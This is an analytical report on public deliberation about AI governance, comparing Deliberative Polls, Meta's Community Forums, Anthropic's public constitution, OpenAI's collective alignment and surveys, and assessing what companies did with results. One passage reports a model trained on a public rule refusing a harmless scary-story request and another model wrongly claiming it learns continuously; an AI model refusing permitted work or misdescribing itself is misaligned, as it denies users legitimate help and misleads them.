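Sandefur and colleagues cite several critics who doubt that deliberating in groups improves opinions. Sanders argued in 1997 that men, the rich and the educated would impose their views. Sunstein predicted in 2002 that groups would move toward more extreme versions of what their members already thought. Humphreys and colleagues found in 2006 that discussion leaders had largely driven the results of a national consultation on oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe.

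Pooled data from 21 Deliberative Polls, most of them held face to face, allow a test of the first two worries. They cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. With opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, a group's polarization on an issue is

direction × (average after − average before)

where the direction is +1 if the group started above the midpoint and −1 if it started below. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.70 scores +0.10, and so does a group that goes from 0.40 to 0.30. A group that goes from 0.60 to 0.55 has become more moderate and scores −0.05. The measure of domination works the same way, except that the direction is toward the initial average of the group's men, or of its richer or better-educated members.

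Groups polarized in 45 percent of cases and became more moderate in most of the rest, with an average polarization score of −0.02. They moved toward the views of the advantaged slightly less often than away from them, and average movement toward the views of men, the better educated and the richer was within about 0.01 of zero in each case. Group members became a little more alike in 60 percent of cases. Opinions moved much more, with an average net change of 0.09, so the low scores don't just reflect people keeping their original views.

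The results may differ from Sunstein's prediction partly because participants give their final ratings alone and don't have to agree. The random mix of people in each group probably contributes too.

A critic could still object that the measures track opinions but not who talks or gets interrupted. An average near zero could also hide groups that a few members dominated, if enough other groups moved the opposite way. Random errors in the first survey bias the domination score downward. For example, if the men in a group happen to give unusually high first answers, they raise the group's average. When that average falls back in the second survey, the group appears to have moved away from the men.

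In the Tanzanian trial, Sandefur and colleagues avoided that last problem by assigning people to groups at random and checking whether those with more favorable groupmates ended up more favorable themselves. They found no sign of this, or that the views of men, the rich or the educated had extra influence. But with only 25 groups at a time, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence. The evidence is firmer for facilitators, whose own opinions had almost no relation to participants' final opinions, unlike in São Tomé.

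None of these data come from forums on consumer AI, where people who already use it may be the most likely to dominate. In the 2023 forum, users and non-users of chatbots mostly moved toward each other. This hints that the users did not simply persuade the non-users, since in that case mainly the non-users would have moved.

### How long the changes last

The Tanzanian researchers did the second survey by phone weeks after the event, when participants were back home among people who had not attended. The changes in opinion were still present, so they are unlikely to have come only from the mood of the event or a wish to please the organizers. The trial can't show whether the changes lasted for months or years. Only 7 percent of the original respondents were missing from the phone survey, and the researchers calculated that the effects on opinions about exports and cash payments would be at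 least 0.2 standard deviations even under unfavorable assumptions about the missing respondents.

The published reports on the 2023 chatbot forum and the American forum on glasses include no surveys later than the one taken after the event. Opinions on AI may not last as long as opinions on gas revenue, because AI products change quickly and people keep gaining experience with them. For example, someone who accepted a chatbot's memory in October 2023 was judging a much less capable system than the one they might be using a year later.

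If the effect of deliberating fades, that would matter less to a company that only wants to know what people think once they have heard the arguments, because forgetting the arguments later doesn't make their answer wrong. It would matter more to a company that changes a product because of a forum, since the product's users would include people who never attended and perhaps former participants who have gone back to their old opinion. Surveying participants and controls again after six months would show how often participants go back.

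## How the results compare with those of other methods

A Deliberative Poll takes each participant a weekend and needs vetted materials and a panel of experts. Other organizations have used quicker methods to ask the public about AI, and some have let people write their own rules. A few of their questions overlap with the forums' questions, so comparing the answers can show how much a result depends on the method.

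### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, which advised the companies behind the industry-wide forum, holds an online dialogue about AI about every two months. Sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to the organization's *Global Dialogues*. Participants answer set questions, write short replies and mark which of other people's replies they agree with. AI companies, governments and other outside groups can submit questions.

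The sixth round, in 2025, covered AI agents and had 1,037 participants from about 60 countries. The project developed this round with the industry-wide forum and used the findings to inform the forum.

Prolific, the firm that recruits the participants, matches the sample to each region's share of the world's population. The match within regions is looser because, where people were hard to reach, Prolific took participants from any country in the region, first come, first served.

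Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measures how closely these samples resemble the world. Hadfield works for the project, so this is a self-assessment, though not a flattering one. For every combination of country, gender and age group, the index compares the group's share of the sample (p) with its share of the population (q):

index = 1 − ½ × Σ |p − q|

If a population is half Indian and half Nigerian but 80 percent of the sample is Indian, the index is 1 − ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.7, because 30 percent of the sample would have to be Nigerian instead of Indian to match the population.

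The sixth round scored 0.34. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 people could score only 0.79, because there are far more combinations than people. But Hadfield also calculates that, after weighting, the round is about as precise as a random sample of 202 people. Its margin of error is therefore about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a random sample of 1,037 people. The round's sample includes especially few rural people.

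The dialogue had an average of 17 people per country, so it is a rough guide to opinion across the world and almost no guide to opinion in any one country. The forums used nationally representative samples, so they are a better guide to opinion within the countries they covered than to opinion across the world.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, tried letting the public write a chatbot's rules. The company trains its models partly with a list of principles called a "constitution". During training, a model compares possible responses and picks the one that best fits a principle, for example the one that is "least threatening or aggressive".

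For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because trials without this filter had produced many useless answers.

The organizers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants voted on the statements they saw and could then add their own for others to vote on. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that could not be implemented through training, which left 275 statements.

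Software sorted the voters into two groups by similarity of opinion. The researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated rates of agreement with a statement to get its score, which they call "group-aware consensus". Suppose 98 percent of the larger group (708 people) and 50 percent of the smaller one (386 people) agree with a statement. About 81 percent of all voters agree, but the score is 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49, which is below the cutoff of 0.723, so the statement fails. If 90 percent of each group agree, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

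The researchers set the agreement cutoff at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. This made the two lists easier to compare, but it isn't a reason to think 0.723 is the right amount of agreement to require for a rule.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the exercise as a step toward more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly answers this objection by giving the smaller group a near-veto, but it doesn't protect minorities too small to form a group, such as 30 people with an unusual disability.

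The final text had 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did equally well in tests of language and math, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

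Some of the public's rules had odd effects. One rule favored the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it declined a request for a scary story. Another favored responses that indicate "learning from mistakes". When the researchers asked this model whether it could learn new things, it answered that it was designed to learn continuously. The other model correctly answered that its knowledge came from its initial training.

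Participants voted on short statements without hearing what a rule might do in practice. In a Deliberative Poll, someone in the group or on the expert panel might have pointed out the problems a rule could cause.

Anthropic wrote in the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added a principle on disability rights from this experiment to Claude's constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote in its *2024 Annual Report* that it had demonstrated the approach in 2023 and scaled and adapted it in 2024.

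### OpenAI's work on public input

OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their choices. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants, who hadn't read the Spec, agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

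The 80 percent figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model learned about people's preferences rather than from the Spec itself.

OpenAI adopted some changes to the Spec, postponed others and rejected some. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists tailored political content and erotica for adults as the two areas where OpenAI did not adopt the proposals. Researchers and a reasoning model had inferred the proposals from people's rankings and comments, and OpenAI did not ask participants afterwards whether they agreed with the proposals.

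Participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) could also write their own criteria for a good response. The released data include about 15,000 criteria, some written by participants and some prepared in advance. In one prompt, a manager wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. The highly rated criteria included warning the manager about the legal penalties and challenging the stereotype behind the question. However, nobody else saw or rated the criteria that a participant added.

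The team tested the criteria by scoring new responses and asking 982 people to rank them. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60 percent of the time, but the scores matched the group's combined ranking for about 75 percent of pairs. People often disagreed with one another, and averaging their rankings cancels out some of the disagreement.

### Citizens' assemblies

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote a joint text on how the EU should approach the technology.

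An assembly's members can change the question they are given. The 2023 forum offered four set answers on how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot. An assembly could have recommended something else, such as requiring a chatbot to say so whenever a user asks. Its members would also have had to settle conflicts between their recommendations, which participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to do.

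The drawback of an assembly is its small sample. A vote among 60 people has a margin of error of about 13 points even if they are a perfect random sample, so an assembly's text is a poor measure of how many people in the country would agree with it. For the same reason, an assembly can't produce percentages that are comparable with those from the other methods.

### Surveys with and without a briefing

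The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs surveys that resemble a Deliberative Poll without the discussion. Respondents learn about a proposal and evaluate arguments before they give their opinion. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) draws on a national survey of 2,509 American adults in February 2026 and surveys of another 19,564 in competitive states and congressional districts in May and June. All of the respondents came from opt-in panels, and the response rate for the national survey was 7.6 percent.

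The briefing doesn't seem to lead people to accept every argument they read. The University of Maryland reports that respondents in the program's 2025 survey were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but that bipartisan majorities still supported all five domestic proposals.

In ordinary surveys, people give their views without being briefed first. For one such survey, the polling firm YouGov and the media intelligence firm Meltwater questioned 9,869 adults in seven countries in February and March 2026, Angelo reports in *Consumers demand AI transparency from brands, global study finds*.

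| Method and example | Sample | Information | Discussion | Output | Commissioned or run by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Poll: chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 people in 4 countries | Briefing materials and experts | Small groups over a weekend | Ratings of set proposals, before and after | Meta |
| Online dialogue: agents, 2025 | 1,037 people in about 60 countries | Questions and scenarios | Written replies and votes, for up to an hour | Percentages and comments | Collective Intelligence Project |
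| Statements and votes: public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 Americans | Short instructions | Votes on one another's statements | 75 principles | Anthropic |
| Ranking responses: Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Sample responses | None | Rankings and criteria | OpenAI |
| Citizens' assembly: Belgium, 2024 | 60 people | Experts | Three weekends | Joint text | Belgian government |
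| Survey with briefing: AI laws, 2026 | 2,509 Americans | Briefing and arguments | None | Percentages | Program for Public Consultation |
| Ordinary survey: AI content, 2026 | 9,869 people in 7 countries | None | None | Percentages | Meltwater and YouGov |

### Must an AI identify itself?

The methods produced similar results on disclosure. After deliberating, more than 90 percent of participants in each country of the 2023 forum wanted chatbots to give some notice. In the Meltwater survey, 86 percent wanted brands to disclose content made with generative AI. The Program for Public Consultation found that 86 percent of Americans would require labels on publicly distributed deepfakes. These results concern different kinds of disclosure and come from studies with different samples, dates and wording, so the preference for some disclosure is unlikely to be the product of any one method.

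The public constitution also has a rule on this, which favors the response that "most identifies that the response is coming from an AI". The rule was based partly on a stricter statement from participants, that the AI should "always identify itself as AI immediately", but the organizers dropped "always" and "immediately" when they converted it into a training principle.

On AI disclosure, deliberation seems to have changed opinions only about how often a chatbot should identify itself. American support for a notice with every answer fell from 34 to 19 percent during the forum. Surveying people only on whether AI should be disclosed would not reveal this change.

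### May an agent act without approval?

About eight in ten participants in the sixth Global Dialogue preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organizing family logistics. Similarly, participants in the industry-wide forum were more open to risky tasks if the user approved the final action.

The dialogue's question was better in one respect, because it asked people to accept a drawback. They preferred the agent to ask them even if that made it slower. It isn't clear whether the forum's proposals mentioned a drawback like this.

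The two results are not independent, however, because the same organizations worked on both projects and the dialogue's findings informed the forum. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that hardly anyone in the dialogue had delegated financial tasks to AI, so most participants were answering about something they had never tried.

The dialogue also covered what should happen when an agent makes a mistake, on which the forum's organizers reported no finding. Three-quarters of the dialogue's participants considered automatic refunds for financial errors very important. Most held the companies that build the agents mainly responsible, ahead of users and regulators.

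### May a chatbot be a romantic partner?

The results on AI romance conflict. About 37 percent of participants in each country of the 2023 forum thought informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, only 17 percent of people consider AI romantic partners acceptable. Eleven percent would consider such a relationship themselves, but only if AI became advanced enough, according to Agnew, the project's research director.

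Deliberation can't explain most of this gap, because support in the forum was at least 26 percent in every country before the discussions began, well above 17 percent. The gap is also too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

The mix of countries may have contributed, but the direction of its effect isn't obvious. In a YouGov survey of nearly 10,000 people in six markets, reported by GMA News, respondents in the Asian markets seemed more accepting of technologically enabled romance than those in the Western ones. If that holds across Asia, a global sample should be more favorable than one from Europe and the Americas. Opinion may also have become less favorable between 2023 and 2025, as people heard more about chatbot companions.

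Wording is the most likely explanation for the difference. The forum's proposal was about what users should be free to do, while the dialogue's question was about what is acceptable, and many people would allow a relationship that they disapprove of. Wording also made a large difference within the forum, where support for users' freedom was higher when the proposal didn't mention romance. The dialogue's participants were also much more positive about companionship without romance, with 54 percent finding AI companions acceptable for lonely people.

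Participants in OpenAI's study judged examples without a briefing, and the company cautions that they evaluated erotica without considering children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance. A Deliberative Poll could present both concerns to people before they answer, although the 2023 proposals on romance did not mention children either.

### Who should regulate?

Americans' support for government regulation of AI can appear to vary widely between surveys. In the 2026 Maryland survey, 80 percent favored a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, including 79 percent of Republicans. But only 39 percent of American participants in the forum on AI glasses wanted governments to decide how people may use the glasses in public. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, December 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to developing AI,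 but voters had little agreement on who should regulate it.

These answers are compatible, partly because the questions differed. The Maryland respondents judged an agency whose tasks were described to them, such as anticipating problems and enforcing regulation, while the forum's participants judged government control over what individuals do with their own glasses. It is also easier to approve of one proposed regulator than to agree on the best of several, so broad support for an agency doesn't mean that most people would choose it over the alternatives.

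Deliberation is again a poor explanation for the difference, because American support for government rules on glasses in public rose during the forum, which brought it closer to the Maryland result. A briefing also doesn't seem necessary to get a large majority for regulation in general. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports an ordinary poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns on AI safety, in which 81 percent of voters in states with competitive Senate races wanted "guardrails" and 6 percent wanted no regulation.

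The results from Asia also need careful interpretation. Global Dialogues participants in Asia reported relatively high trust in AI companies and lower confidence in government, yet 74 percent of Indians in the forum on glasses wanted government to make the rules for public places, while 53 percent wanted companies to make them. Indians may differ from other Asians. People may also consider rules for public places the government's job even if they don't think it does the job well.

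### What the extra effort buys

In these comparisons, question wording explains more of the difference in results than whether people deliberated. An organizer with a limited budget might therefore learn more from testing several versions of a proposal in an ordinary survey than from holding a forum on one version.

A Deliberative Poll is worth the expense when people are likely to change their minds once they hear the arguments. In India, a majority of participants supported always-on glasses before deliberating, but not afterwards. A company that relied on the first survey would have concluded that most Indians wanted the product. With a control group, researchers can also measure how much of such a change is due to the event, which they can't do with a single survey or an assembly's joint text.

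Deliberative forums are a slow way to follow opinion. Meta's forums on AI have taken place about a year apart, with different countries and subjects, while the Collective Intelligence Project repeats some of its questions in every round to track changes.

A Deliberative Poll cannot produce a rule that the participants wrote, because the second survey repeats the first. If a group works out a better rule for always-on glasses on Saturday, such as requiring a light that bystanders can see, participants cannot rate it in Sunday's survey.

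Organizers could get around this by first having the public submit and vote on statements, as Anthropic did, and then using the most popular ones as proposals in a Deliberative Poll. Before deciding whether to keep a rule against scary responses, for example, participants would hear that it could block ghost stories.

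## What the companies asked and what they did with the answers

Meta chooses the subjects of its Community Forums and lists three criteria for them. A topic should be significant for society and technology; difficult, meaning that it involves hard tradeoffs or that people are likely to disagree; and broad, with several possible solutions that affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". In a September 2025 version of the page with these criteria, Meta also wrote that "teams across Meta coordinate" to decide on the questions. The June 2026 version omits that sentence, but nothing in it suggests that anyone else now decides.

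Answers to broad questions stay useful for years, but it is hard to check whether the company followed them. If a forum had asked whether Meta's characters on Instagram may flirt with users, anyone could later open the app and check whether Meta had followed the answer. It is much harder to tell whether a company has made its chatbots "predictable and inoffensive by default".

The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that ran Meta's first forums, had a slightly different list. *Who should make decisions regarding governance of a social media platform* recommends deliberation for topics that "lack a clear internal consensus", presumably inside the company. This is sensible, since there is little point in asking for advice on a settled matter, but it also means the public isn't consulted on the company's settled decisions, which may be the ones people would most like to change.

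Meta says it develops the briefing materials with Stanford's lab and other outside experts, but it doesn't say who drafts the individual proposals or has the final word on them. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, all 56 proposals in the metaverse forum were measures that Meta or other platform owners could carry out. This made the results more useful to Meta but left out anything that only a legislature or a court could do.

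### What the forums did not ask

None of the published proposals asked whether a company should release a product at all. By the 2023 forum, it was late to ask that question. Four weeks earlier, AFP's *Meta technology chief defends tech titan's AI strategy* (2023) reported that Meta had just unveiled chatbots with personalities. The company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told AFP that most of the world's population would have their first experience of generative AI with Meta. Participants could advise on how such chatbots should behave, but too late to affect the design of the first ones.

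Meta could reply that people decide for themselves whether a product should have been released, by using it or ignoring it. That argument holds fairly well for a separate app, less well for a chatbot inside an app that people already use to talk to their friends, and hardly at all for glasses that record bystanders.

The proposals on romance also didn't mention children, although Senator Markey had already written to Meta in September 2023 about the risks of chatbots to young users. He warned that young users might not realize when a chatbot's answer was an advertisement (Markey, 2023). The forum's proposals on personal data, a month later, were about personalizing answers, not advertising. Meta replied to the senator that it would continue to seek feedback from parents and teenagers. Their feedback may be the better way to learn what teenagers need, but it doesn't show what the wider public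 would allow.

But the agenda also invited an answer that could be uncomfortable for the sponsor. In the forum on AI glasses, Meta let participants rate the idea of companies making the rules, and few Americans wanted companies in that role.

### What Meta says it did with the results

Before the chatbot forum, Meta's president of global affairs wrote in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (Clegg, 2023) that companies put "values" into their models to guide them, and that the principles participants chose "could then help inform our systems". That year, Anthropic did something similar by training a model on principles from the public. Meta has not named any model trained this way in its accounts of its forums.

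When the results came out in April 2024, Meta wrote only that its teams had been reviewing them because they could help plan future work. By September 2025 it was crediting the forum with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices to date" in its generative AI products. Its current accounts of the later forums are more modest:

| Forum | What Meta says it did with the results | Product change named |
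|---|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | Added a muting tool to those it offers creators | Yes |
| Chatbots, 2023 | Used them in decisions on notices, memory and a neutral default | Only in general terms |
| Agents, 2024 | Treats them as a step toward understanding people's views | No |
| Agents, 2025 (industry-wide) | Hopes the forum will be a blueprint for further collaboration | No |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Briefs its product teams on them | No |

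An outsider trying to judge whether a forum made a difference would need to know what the company planned beforehand, what participants advised and what the company then did. Meta has never published its plans from before the forums, so the evidence for each of its claims is indirect.

**Mute assist** is a tool in Horizon Worlds, Meta's platform for shared virtual spaces. Depending on the user's settings, it automatically mutes other people's swearing or offers a quick way to mute the speaker. Meta writes that the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in adding it to the tools for people who create worlds.

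The forum could have influenced mute assist, since it took place in December 2022 and Meta began testing the tool in a few worlds in October, apparently of 2023. Meta doesn't mention the forum in its release notes, but companies rarely use release notes to explain why they built something. Before the forum, according to CNET's *As Facebook Plans the Metaverse, It Struggles to Combat Harassment in VR*, Meta was already looking at how best to use AI against harassment, and it had introduced a setting that garbles strangers' voices. The idea therefore probably didn't come from the participants, but they may have persuaded Meta to offer the tool to creators, which is all the company claims.

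Participants mainly recommended measures other than mute assist, which is for public worlds. For members-only spaces with repeated harassment, 63 percent wanted platforms to make the space less visible, and a larger share wanted its creator to take a course in moderation. In its separate account of the metaverse forum, Meta mentions neither the tool nor those recommendations, and calls the event a "proof of concept".

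The tool has also lost much of its original setting. In early 2026 Meta decided to make Horizon Worlds almost entirely a mobile product. Road to VR's *Meta is Permanently Shuttering the VR Version of ‘Horizon Worlds’ in June* (2026) reported that the company would remove Horizon Worlds from its headsets, but Meta later said some worlds would stay.

**A neutral default.** Meta says the 2023 forum helped "a team of design and product experts" choose a more neutral experience as the starting point for AI agents. This is the most believable claim about that forum because it describes a particular decision and roughly who made it. It also matches participants' preference for chatbots that are inoffensive by default. But Meta doesn't say which product it means, when the team decided or what the alternative was. A neutral default is a safe commercial choice for a product with users in many countries,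 so the team might have chosen it anyway.

According to a news story copied in kermit's (2025) blog post *Today's Articles (19/8/2025)*, Mark Zuckerberg scolded managers at meetings in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions. He was also reportedly unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. The story relies on two unnamed people, and the blog's copy is a weak source, but if the story is right, a powerful executive opposed a neutral default.

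Meta says the findings "informed company strategy" on what chatbots remember, and cites participants' support for using past conversations if users know about it. This result would have encouraged any company that already wanted its chatbots to remember things. Meta describes no case in which it changed a plan because participants objected, which would be better evidence of influence. An example would be adding a notice after planning to use past conversations without telling users, an approach only a minority of participants accepted.

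**Notices to users.** Meta also credits the forum with guiding features such as notifications about the use of AI. It had the basic idea earlier, since a paper on its first generative AI features, which Meta seems to have published at their launch in September 2023, already has sections on transparency and on tips for users. Later notices may be a response to state law rather than to the forum. According to the same copied news story, New York and Maine now require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't a real person. In New York the chatbot must do so at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours, which is similar to the periodic reminders that many participants preferred.

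The forums could still have had an influence that outsiders can't see. Meta points out that they often address long-term questions, so the results may affect many decisions over several years. For example, a designer who remembers that people disliked secret use of their conversations might object to a plan in an internal meeting. This is plausible, but outsiders couldn't disprove it even if the forums had changed nothing.

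Meta reports what it does with advice from its Oversight Board much more precisely than what it does with the forums' results. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), the company answers every board recommendation publicly and had committed to carry out, or look into carrying out, 75 percent of them. According to Meta's *Human rights report* for 2025, a board recommendation led the company to give users more detail when it restricts their posts because a government has reported them as illegal. The same report has one sentence on the Community Forums, which mentions only that they gathered views on AI agents. The board's recommendations don't bind Meta either, so the forums' advisory status can't explain the difference.

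### The romantic chatbots

In the 2023 forum, large majorities wanted developers to limit chatbots to friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined acceptable behavior for the company's chatbots. The document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The document listed its approvers, who included legal, public policy and engineering staff and the company's chief ethicist.

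Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. The rules marked the limit of what staff should accept, and the document states that they don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers.

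In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and produce documents for Congress. Markey again asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. Meta instead changed the chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers (The Decoder, 2025). In October 2025, it announced new parental controls and said parents would be able to see what topics their teenagers discuss with AI.

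Legal pressure on Meta over children increased in 2026, though the largest case is about social media rather than what a chatbot may say to a child. Ortutay (2026) reported in *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* that the trial, brought by four states, was due to open on August 18. The states accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of collecting data on under-13s without their parents' consent, which Meta disputes.

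The leaked standards don't prove that Meta ignored its own forum. The participants were adults, and Meta had never agreed to follow the results. The Reuters story also doesn't date the passages, which staff may have written before the forum.

The comparison does show that Meta had not adopted one of the most popular proposals of 2023, to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, almost two years later. That limit would have ruled out romantic conversations with everyone, including children. The changes that followed the Reuters story were for teenagers, which suggests that adults could still have such conversations. In every country, more participants opposed than supported a similar proposal to let informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots.

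Meta could defend this choice, since adults have a claim to decide for themselves and many participants accepted any legal use of a chatbot. But the company's account of the 2023 forum doesn't mention romance, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta weighed the result and rejected it or never considered it.

In the same account, Meta writes that participants stressed the importance of considering vulnerable users, "which has informed our product strategy". This is hard to reconcile with the leaked standards. Meta had published the statement by September 2025, the month after the Reuters story, and kept it in the March 2026 version. Perhaps different employees worked on strategy and content standards. If so, the people who decided what a chatbot may say to a child either had not heard the participants' concern or were not persuaded by it.

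Meta removed the passages in the same month that it received Reuters' questions, 22 months after the forum's participants had given their views on romance. On this subject, Meta evidently responded quickly to a news story and the threat of an investigation, but there is no sign that it did the same for the survey results.

### Statements and commitments from the other companies

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement of the industry-wide forum's results refers to "cross-industry commitment" but lists nothing that any company has committed to do. In the announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, says the results underscore the importance of security, privacy and safeguards, which she describes as areas Cohere already focuses on. The announcement also quotes Meta, but not DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle or PayPal.

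For example, DoorDash could commit that, from a certain date, its agent will not place an order until the user has approved it. Unlike a statement that the company finds a result important, this commitment could be tested by anyone who places an order.

The closest thing to joint action is the Safe AI Agent Consortium, which *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes as an "emerging alliance". Its core members include all six sponsors of the forum, as well as Anthropic and Stanford. They are working on shared guidelines for AI agents and may later add benchmarks and safety tests. A related project aims to produce open-source tools.

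The guidelines will be based on a model with three "pillars". The first, transparency, means that people can see what an agent is doing from start to finish. The second, accountability, requires a record of each decision, the reasons for it and whether a human or the AI made it. The third, trustworthiness, requires the agent to hand risky decisions to a human and to stop if something goes wrong. A large payment, for example, would automatically go to a person for review. These reviews can become less frequent as an agent proves reliable, but a human has to approve each increase in its autonomy.

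This resembles the approval step that participants in the industry-wide forum wanted before an agent completes a risky action. But the model doesn't seem to come from them. The paper appeared in January 2026, two months after the forum, but it partly describes the forums as still to come and cites none of their results. It says the public's views will guide the work. Siu, one of the paper's authors, helps run the forums, so she is well placed to make that happen.

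The paper also doesn't specify who the approving human is. In its main example, an agent drafts and sends group emails for a business, and employees check the text and the list of recipients. But participants in the forum considered agents that act for a user. A bank could follow the paper's model by having a clerk review a $5,000 payment without asking the customer.

In another example, about responsibility for mistakes, an agent orders food without accounting for the customer's allergy. With good records, investigators could tell whether the customer was unclear, the restaurant failed to check the order, or the language model left the allergy out of its summary. That would identify the source of the mistake, but not necessarily who should pay for it.

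### The case against corporate forums

Malkin and Alnemr studied the deliberative projects of four technology companies. They asked why each company had commissioned its project, what the participants' remit was and what the project led to. Critics can find fault with Meta's forums on all three counts.

The forums' remit never included whether a product should exist, so participants gave every answer on the assumption that it would, however fair the materials and experts were.

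How companies use the forums' results is open to a similar complaint. A company with no duty to respond can publicize the results it likes and leave out the others. The first finding on Meta's list in April 2024 was that most participants thought AI had had a positive impact, and that more of them thought so after deliberating. This finding is favorable to AI companies but doesn't tell them how to design a chatbot.

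In March 2026, Meta revised its account of the 2024 forum, adding that the results suggest the public in the participating regions "supports a vision for personalized AI". Meta also added that "personal superintelligence" is on the horizon and that AI products will be "deeply empowering". The revised account lists no product changes that resulted from the forum.

Critics suspect that companies commission forums to gain legitimacy while giving up little. The Behavioural Insights Team wrote that policies made with users' input are "more likely to be widely recognized as legitimate", in an article that also applauds its client, Meta. But people will presumably see a policy as more legitimate only if they think the participants influenced it. If they think so when the participants had no influence, the company gets the credit without giving up any control. The participants may have expected too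 much. After the metaverse forum, 79 percent of them were confident that Meta would take the results seriously in its decisions.

Ovadya, who had promoted the approach and seen Meta's process from the inside, also raised this objection. He was excited by the process as a proof of concept, but in a passage reprinted by The Living Library, he wrote that participants would need "greater power and agency" for it to be truly democratic, and that it would have to be more public.

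In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac goes much further and proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with the authority to govern the algorithms of large platforms. Aytac argues that this would restrain the companies without giving governments too much power. Such a board could have struck the passages on children from Meta's standards if it had the right to see them. It would need far more time and expertise than a weekend allows, and a law to give it its powers, since no company is likely to hand them over.

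The forums fall short even by a standard in Stanford CDDRL's summary of the 2024 event, which describes the idea behind deliberative democracy as a right of affected people to communicate about a policy and "to understand the reasons for its adoption". The forums give people a good opportunity to communicate, but explaining the reasons is up to the company, and Meta has rarely done so.

### The replies, and whether Meta kept its promises

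Outside reviewers check the briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which is a good safeguard against slanted arguments. It does much less to prevent a narrow agenda, because the reviewers don't choose the topic.

A stronger reply is that the results were published. The full reports behind Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* contain findings that a maker of smart glasses is unlikely to have wanted, such as majorities against always-on glasses in both countries. Critics could compare Meta's chatbot rules with the public's views on romance only because Stanford had published the ratings. Most companies keep their market research private. The industry-wide forum was less open, since the organizers' summaries give no percentages.

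Meta and Stanford have also made several promises about what would happen after the forums. Harris made the first of them in 2022. In 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced more, which it said were a reaction to feedback from stakeholders:

| Promise | What has happened publicly |
|---|---|
| 2022: publish the metaverse results with a response and explain any actions | Stanford published the results in June 2023. Clegg's announcement that day named no action. Meta later mentioned mute assist. |
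| 2025: share more about how Meta uses the results, with updates throughout the year | Meta gives a general account for the 2023 forum, with the same wording in September 2025 and March 2026. It names no product change for any later forum. |
| 2025: hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them the findings and Meta's response | Meta's accounts of the forums don't mention any calls. |
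| 2025: research how AI could support deliberation | Researchers from Stanford and Meta published a study on choosing questions for the experts. |
| 2025: support independent researchers, leading to a conference | Several papers and conference abstracts use data from the forums. |

Meta and Stanford have kept their promises about research better than their other promises. They also promised to disclose the forums' impact, but have disclosed little that an outsider can check. The calls may have taken place without publicity. Whether they did matters because participants are the people most likely to notice if a company misdescribes their advice.

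Meta could respond properly to the 2024 forum with little work by publishing a table that gives its decision on each of the 19 proposals and a sentence of explanation. Since the results are only advice, "We decided against this because it would make the agent too slow" would be an acceptable answer. Meta already does something similar for the Oversight Board.

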